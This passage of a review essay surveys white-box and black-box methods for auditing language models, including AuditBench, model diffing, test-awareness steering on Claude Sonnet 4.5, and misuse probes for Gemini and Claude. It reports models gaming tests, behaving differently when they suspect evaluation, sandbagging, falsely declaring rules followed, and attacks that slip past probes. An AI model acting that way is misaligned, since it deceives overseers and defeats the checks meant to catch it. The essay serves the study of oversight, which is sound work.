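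SAEs sometimes made a large difference. On one model that is sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 with SAE latents, several of which concerned regulation and government. But it succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. No white-box tool helped with the model that flatters Anthropic's researchers. On the versions of that model with gentler concealment training, user sampling with a second model revealed the trigger in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, because the target kept generating users who said they worked at Anthropic.

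The lead of black-box tools also depends on which models are tested. Text completion with a second model succeeded on 86.6% and 82.6% of attempts for the two groups trained on documents, which implies an average of about 31% for the other two. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour is likely to generate similar text when it continues raw text. On the hardest group, which combined conversations with KTO, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

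The comparison was also uneven because the second model could write 100 prompts at a time on any theme the agent suggested, while the SAE, logit lens and oracle tools always returned readings from the same 50 generic prompts. If a behaviour needs a trigger that none of those prompts contains, it may leave little trace in the activations. So *AuditBench* shows that these white-box tools performed worse as the team built them, but not how they would perform with prompts chosen during the investigation.

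### When the agent has the evidence and still fails

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent by checking whether its output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent, a mismatch the team calls the tool-to-agent gap.

In two-thirds of the attempts where the agent had plain text completion as a tool, it never tried it. When it had prefilling, it often forced the target to begin with words the target would probably have written anyway.

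Other tools misled the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those faults. The Petri summaries mostly came from scenarios about sabotage. Agents that read them questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of the agents that read the summaries used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents with chat alone almost never raised.

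The agent also misread good evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The SAE tool reported latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. It made a similar mistake with Petri, a black-box tool. Petri's summaries directly described another model's growing enthusiasm over a conversation, and the agent mistook it for flattery.

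Qwen3-14B had similar trouble in Guo and colleagues' audit, where it barely used latents that contained nearly all the information it needed. Both auditors were small models, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow as agents improve. If so, a tool's score depends on the agent's ability as well as the tool's quality, and a better agent could change these rankings. Human auditors would also need separate tests, since they may fail in different ways.

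### Comparing a model with its earlier self

An auditor with a copy of the model from before its last round of training can look for what changed. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at ICML 2026, tested two methods for doing this on the *AuditBench* models.

The white-box method subtracts the old weights from the new ones. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the difference for each weight matrix into simple parts, ordered by size:

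W_new − W_old = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The method keeps only the first and largest part. This is meant to isolate the planted behaviour. It substantially outperformed earlier methods on models trained on documents, but stayed near the baseline on models trained on conversations.

The black-box method, adversarial decoding, compares the two models' scores for each possible next token and exaggerates the difference. Words that training made slightly more likely then appear in the text, even if the model would otherwise almost never produce them. This method performed as well as the white-box method. It also worked when a model prompted to behave safely replaced the old model as the reference. Auditors need the scores for each token, which an ordinary chat window doesn't provide.

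*AuditBench* may suit the white-box method unusually well. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour with a small add-on to the weights, which can change each matrix in at most 64 independent directions. The largest part of that change could easily contain most of the behaviour. Full training can change a matrix in thousands of directions, and a flaw acquired that way need not be in the largest part of the change.

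### Do planted problems resemble natural ones?

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this limitation more generally, citing evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, easily interpreted part of a model's activations, whereas a problem that develops throughout training may be more spread out. This should make planted behaviours easier for white-box tools to find, so it is discouraging that those tools did no better than chat on average.

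Planted problems may be unrealistically easy to conceal or expose, depending on the training. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company but didn't train them to hide it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. The team concludes that its audits would probably catch a current Claude model that was openly attempting sabotage. The sample is small, and a method that catches only half of all saboteurs would still catch all three one time in eight. The result also provides little evidence about whether audits would catch a saboteur that hides.

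Models can hide problems from black-box methods too. In another auditing game, by Taylor and colleagues, some models deliberately underperformed on tests of their abilities. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access wasn't enough to identify them.

A more basic difficulty is that the designers of a benchmark can plant only problems they have thought of, since they need to know the answer to score the auditor. If an agent finds a real fault that nobody planted, the benchmark counts it as a miss. When faults arise naturally, nobody knows how many the auditor overlooked. Descriptions of activations led Anthropic to a fault in Claude Opus 4.6's training data, but the company had already noticed replies in the wrong language and was investigating them.

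*AuditBench* contained a fault that nobody had planned. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model read 11,060 transcripts of the agent's investigations and look for behaviour they hadn't planted. In 20.3% of them, the target had finished its answer and then invented the user's reply. Nearly all of these came from models trained with KTO. The team traced the fault to the training data, where an average of 11.2% of examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran the experiments. Reading the models' output was enough to find this fault, but a fault that appears in a fifth of transcripts is far easier to notice than one that appears only after a rare trigger.

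## Where a finding about internals changed a decision

Benchmarks measure how well auditors find planted faults. Developers have also used white-box methods on models they were about to release. The best-known case is Anthropic's 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### A model that recognised its tests

Anthropic checks for misconduct with honeypots, which are invented scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong. In one, a model working as a company assistant learns that a compliance scan will soon expose its own misconduct, and it has a chance to delete the evidence without leaving a record. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of these scenarios. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of 100, but it remarked more than 80% of the time that the situation looked like a test. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test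 could get the same score.

To find out how much the suspicion mattered, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. They labelled the latent whose activity rose most on the honeypots "fake or suspicious content". They measured its activity on the prompts alone, so the model's own remarks about tests can't have caused the rise.

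They then collected 14 vectors that might represent test awareness. Ten were SAE latents, and four came from pairs of prompts. One of those four was the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" minus the activation at the end of the same sentence with "real" instead of "fictional". They reran the scenarios while steering the model away from one vector at a time, at every token.

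| Model | Misaligned actions, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, unchanged | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.5, steered along random latents (ten tried) | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.5, steered away from test awareness | 0–5 for most vectors, 8–9 at most |
| Sonnet 4, unchanged | About 11 |

The random latents are an important control, because they show that an arbitrary push of similar size doesn't make the model misbehave.

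The top figure is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in real use. It is the highest of 14 results, and even without that selection, a count of 8 in 100 is compatible with an underlying rate from about 3.5% to 15%. The researchers also adjusted the steering strength by trial and error to find the largest visible effect that left the text coherent.

Steering had a smaller effect in other scenarios. In those about sabotaging research, it raised misconduct from zero to a few per cent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. In those about financial crime, misconduct stayed at zero. Steering affected an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 more than the final one, which suggests that later training improved the model's behaviour as well as its ability to recognise tests.

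Anthropic also considers less interesting explanations. A vector might represent both test awareness and ethical behaviour, so that removing one removes some of the other. The prompt pairs contain nothing good or bad, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning. In one transcript, the steered model deleted the incriminating files without any of the deliberation that usually comes before such an act.

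Evidence from unsteered runs is weak. From 1,000 responses by the earlier version, the researchers set aside those that mentioned a test and used the latents' activity to predict which of the rest were misaligned. The predictions were only slightly better than chance.

### What steering added to reading the answers

When Sonnet 4.5 recognised a test, it usually wrote that down, so white-box methods weren't needed to discover this awareness. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model, couldn't rule out that the awareness partly caused its low rates of deception.

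The researchers also confirmed the trend with a black-box method that, like adversarial decoding, exaggerates the difference between two models' output scores. At each token they calculated

amplified score = new model's score + α × (new model's score − old model's score)

and sampled text from the result. With a positive α, the amplified model remarked on tests more often, and often sooner, than Sonnet 4.5 did.

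The steering experiment estimated how much the awareness affected behaviour, which neither of the other methods does. The main alternative is to write tests that the model can't distinguish from real work. That takes more effort, but it measures the model people will use instead of an altered one.

The SAE latents had no clear advantage over the prompt pairs as steering vectors. In longer simulated conversations, the two vectors that stood out for causing several kinds of concerning behaviour were the "fake or suspicious content" latent and the fictional-or-real pair, which needed only two short sentences and no training. The SAE was more useful for suggesting which concepts had grown stronger during training.

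Only Anthropic has access to Sonnet 4.5's activations, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment, but they can assess its conclusion from other evidence. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that test awareness isn't the main reason for the model's better results, since it also improved in situations where it had no way of knowing it was in a test. Researchers can also check the method on other models. Hua describes a project using models deliberately trained to act differently under evaluation. Researchers know how such a model acts when it isn't expecting a test, so they can see whether steering brings that behaviour out.

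### How the evidence entered release decisions

The audit is good evidence that white-box methods can change how developers interpret a test result, but much weaker evidence that these methods change releases. The white-box section of the system card ends with a call for more realistic tests and for white-box audits to become a standard part of safety testing before release, but it doesn't describe any change to the release of Sonnet 4.5.

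The card does explain the decision to release the model under ASL-3, the third level in Anthropic's scale of safeguards. Anthropic based this decision on tests of the model's capabilities, such as its knowledge of biological weapons, and on comparisons with earlier models.

Later audits used white-box evidence in much the same way. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations seem largely to distinguish tests from real use, but that test awareness has had only modest effects on behaviour so far. The first finding is a caveat on the behavioural results, which are still the main measurements.

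The audit of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, examined a case from training in which the model had to write a program without macros, which are shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code. The model used one anyway, then added a line declaring that it hadn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their activation verbalizer, and its descriptions referred to misleading a grader, although the model had written nothing of the kind. Anyone who read the program could have spotted the false declaration, but the verbalizer added a possible motive, which would matter to a developer deciding whether the model was careless or deceptive.

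The same team plans to change how it conducts future audits by adding verbalizer-based checks for whether a model recognizes that it is being tested without saying so. Outsiders will be able to judge the value of this change only if Anthropic also publishes what it did with the results.

### Replies in the wrong language

The Claude Opus 4.6 audit led to a more concrete discovery about early versions of the model, which sometimes answered English questions in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five conversations, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The descriptions of its activations mentioned the language it would switch to well before it wrote any of it, and almost never mentioned any other foreign language. Verbalizers often invent details, but random invention would also have produced references to the wrong languages.

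In the Russian conversation, the user's mention of vodka does not seem to explain why the model replied in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

The descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented its user as a non-native English speaker. The researchers hypothesized that someone had translated foreign prompts in the training data into English but left the responses in the original language, which would have taught the model to look for hints of a user's "real" language and reply in it. They later found such examples in the training data.

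A simpler search might have found them too. A program could identify the language of every prompt and response in the training data, then list the pairs that don't match. The list would also include legitimate examples, such as requests for translations, but a person could sort through a sample in an afternoon. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report trying this, so the case shows that the verbalizer was helpful, but not that it was necessary.

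They also don't say whether Anthropic corrected the data. Finding faulty examples makes the explanation plausible, but the best test would be to retrain the model without them and see whether it stops switching languages. Only Anthropic has the model and data to do this.

The team used the verbalizer on a second oddity in Opus 4.6. On one maths problem, the model's working repeatedly gave 24, yet it kept answering 48. This time the researchers already suspected that the model had memorised a wrong answer during training, and the verbalizer helped them test that.

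### Probes that guard Gemini

Companies have gone furthest in applying linear probes and slightly more complex versions of them, which they use to detect misuse. Having a second, equally capable language model read every request instead could double the cost.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The task is difficult because a request to break into a system can look very much like a request to secure one. It became harder when the requests were long. A standard linear probe scores each token and takes the average:

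score = (1/n) × Σ w·x_j

where *x_j* is the activation at token *j*, *w* is the probe's list of weights and *n* is the number of tokens. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score 5 each and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 500 tokens the average is 0.2, so a probe with a cut-off of zero raises an alarm. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens the average is almost exactly −1, and the attack goes unnoticed.

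Taking the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average solves this problem, but a very long harmless prompt has many chances to include a misleading token. One probe of this kind caught every long attack but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The team's preferred design takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens, then uses the highest of those averages.

| Monitor | Missed attacks in long prompts | Missed attacks spread over several messages | Missed attacks rewritten as stories | False alarms on ordinary short coding requests |
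|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging linear probe | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 1.05% |
| Preferred probe | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, given instructions | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.3% |

The preferred probe did well on long prompts even though its training data contained none. Training an older design on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much. However, the preferred probe missed about twice as many attacks as the language model did when the attacks were spread over several messages or disguised as stories.

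Kramár and colleagues combine such figures into one error rate, in which a false alarm on an ordinary request counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.04% and the preferred probe 2.64%. They write that another of their probes outperforms every language model tested, but in their reported results Flash has a lower error rate than all the probes. The margins of error are wide enough that the order could change.

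The probe's main advantage is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The team got its lowest error by letting the probe decide the clear cases and sending the uncertain 8% to Flash, although the margins of error overlap here too. A probe may therefore be most useful for making a language-model monitor affordable.

Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the misuse probes that Google has since deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. This meets the definition of an actionable finding more clearly than either audit does, because Google deployed a monitor and the researchers had compared the design with what the company would otherwise have used. But the researchers who made the comparison work for Google, and several of the test sets were artificial. The researchers also warn that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to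 the defence.

### Probes that guard Claude

Anthropic uses a similar arrangement to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a linear probe that reads activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it writes. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for the purpose reads the conversation, and the system combines their scores:

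final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × language model

Anthropic tested this system in a shadow deployment on a month of real traffic from December 2025. In a shadow deployment, a system normally scores requests without acting on them. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05%.

The probe-based system used a fortieth of the computation needed to have a language model check everything, though part of that saving came from newer models and more efficient software. A comparison with an earlier two-stage system, which used a small language model for the first check, is a fairer measure of the probe's contribution. The probe-based system needed about an eighth as much computation as the earlier one, but it flagged more traffic (0.050% compared with 0.036%).

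The evidence that the system is also harder to defeat is weaker than it looks. Anthropic paid people to search for jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards. They found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts against the system with the probe, compared with five in 569,000 against the two-stage system without it. If both systems were equally robust, testers would still find one or none in 198,000 attempts almost half the time. So the results support the claim that the probe saved a lot of computation without an obvious loss of protection, but they don't show that it improved protection.

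Better evidence of improvement comes from about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people tried to get dangerous information. The probe alone did almost as well as the trained version of Haiku 4.5. Combining the two worked better than combining two language models, because the probe's mistakes overlapped less with Haiku's. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for these combinations on the same exchanges they used for scoring, which inflates the result a little, but equal weights did nearly as well. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions.

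This system has had more outside scrutiny than those in the other cases. Cunningham and colleagues thank the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and the research group FAR.AI for attacking various versions of it. They don't report those groups' findings separately, so readers can't tell which version each group attacked or what it found.

Anthropic has since extended the approach to hacking. Cyber Security News reports that the company developed six probes for cyber misuse to accompany Claude Opus 4.6. The probes flag suspicious activity as the model writes. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic can now block traffic it identifies as malicious.

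Before relying on a probe, the developers tested whether the probe could separate misuse from ordinary use. They didn't need to know how a model understands a dangerous request, which none of these probes explains.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Outside safety, an insight into a model could also change what an expert does. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues searched its activations for chess ideas that human players might not have.

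The researchers extracted candidate concepts from AlphaZero without specifying any in advance. They kept a concept only if it could be taught to another AI agent, which showed that it carried useful information, and if it was new, which they judged by comparing AlphaZero's games with human ones. Since the concepts had no names, the researchers turned each one into a set of chess puzzles and used some of the continuations AlphaZero had considered to explain it. Four of the world's top grandmasters then studied the puzzles for a fixed time to test whether people could understand and apply the concepts.

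The check with another AI agent is a strength, because it doesn't depend on anyone finding a concept plausible. The results with human players are harder to interpret. Grandmasters already learn from chess programs by studying their moves, so the study should compare them with players who spend the same time on AlphaZero positions chosen without using its activations, but four players are too few to divide into groups. Schut and colleagues describe the work as a first step towards understanding what people can learn from AI.

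Trying this in medicine and the natural sciences would matter more, but the proposals for scientific models that Orgad and colleagues describe are still unproven.

### The best case for each method

Most of these cases come from the companies that built the models. Those companies chose which successes to publish, and outsiders usually lack the access needed to repeat the work.

| Method | Best documented use | Comparison made | Independent confirmation |
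|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | Detecting misuse of Gemini and Claude | Language models doing the same job | Outside groups attacked versions of Anthropic's system, without separately published results |
| Steering vectors | Estimating how far test awareness improved Sonnet 4.5's results | Random vectors and an older model | None of the estimate, though Apollo Research raised the same concern |
| Sparse autoencoders | Suggesting which concepts grew stronger as Sonnet 4.5 trained | Prompt pairs, which steered about as well | None |
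| Activation verbalizers | Tracing Opus 4.6's language switching to its training data | None with a direct search of the data | None, though Anthropic found matching data |
| Attribution graphs | Checking why Opus 4.6 ignored a faulty calculator | A verbalizer, which gave the same explanation | None |
| Concept extraction | Turning AlphaZero's ideas into chess puzzles | Human games, to check that the ideas were new | Four grandmasters took part, but no separate team repeated the study |
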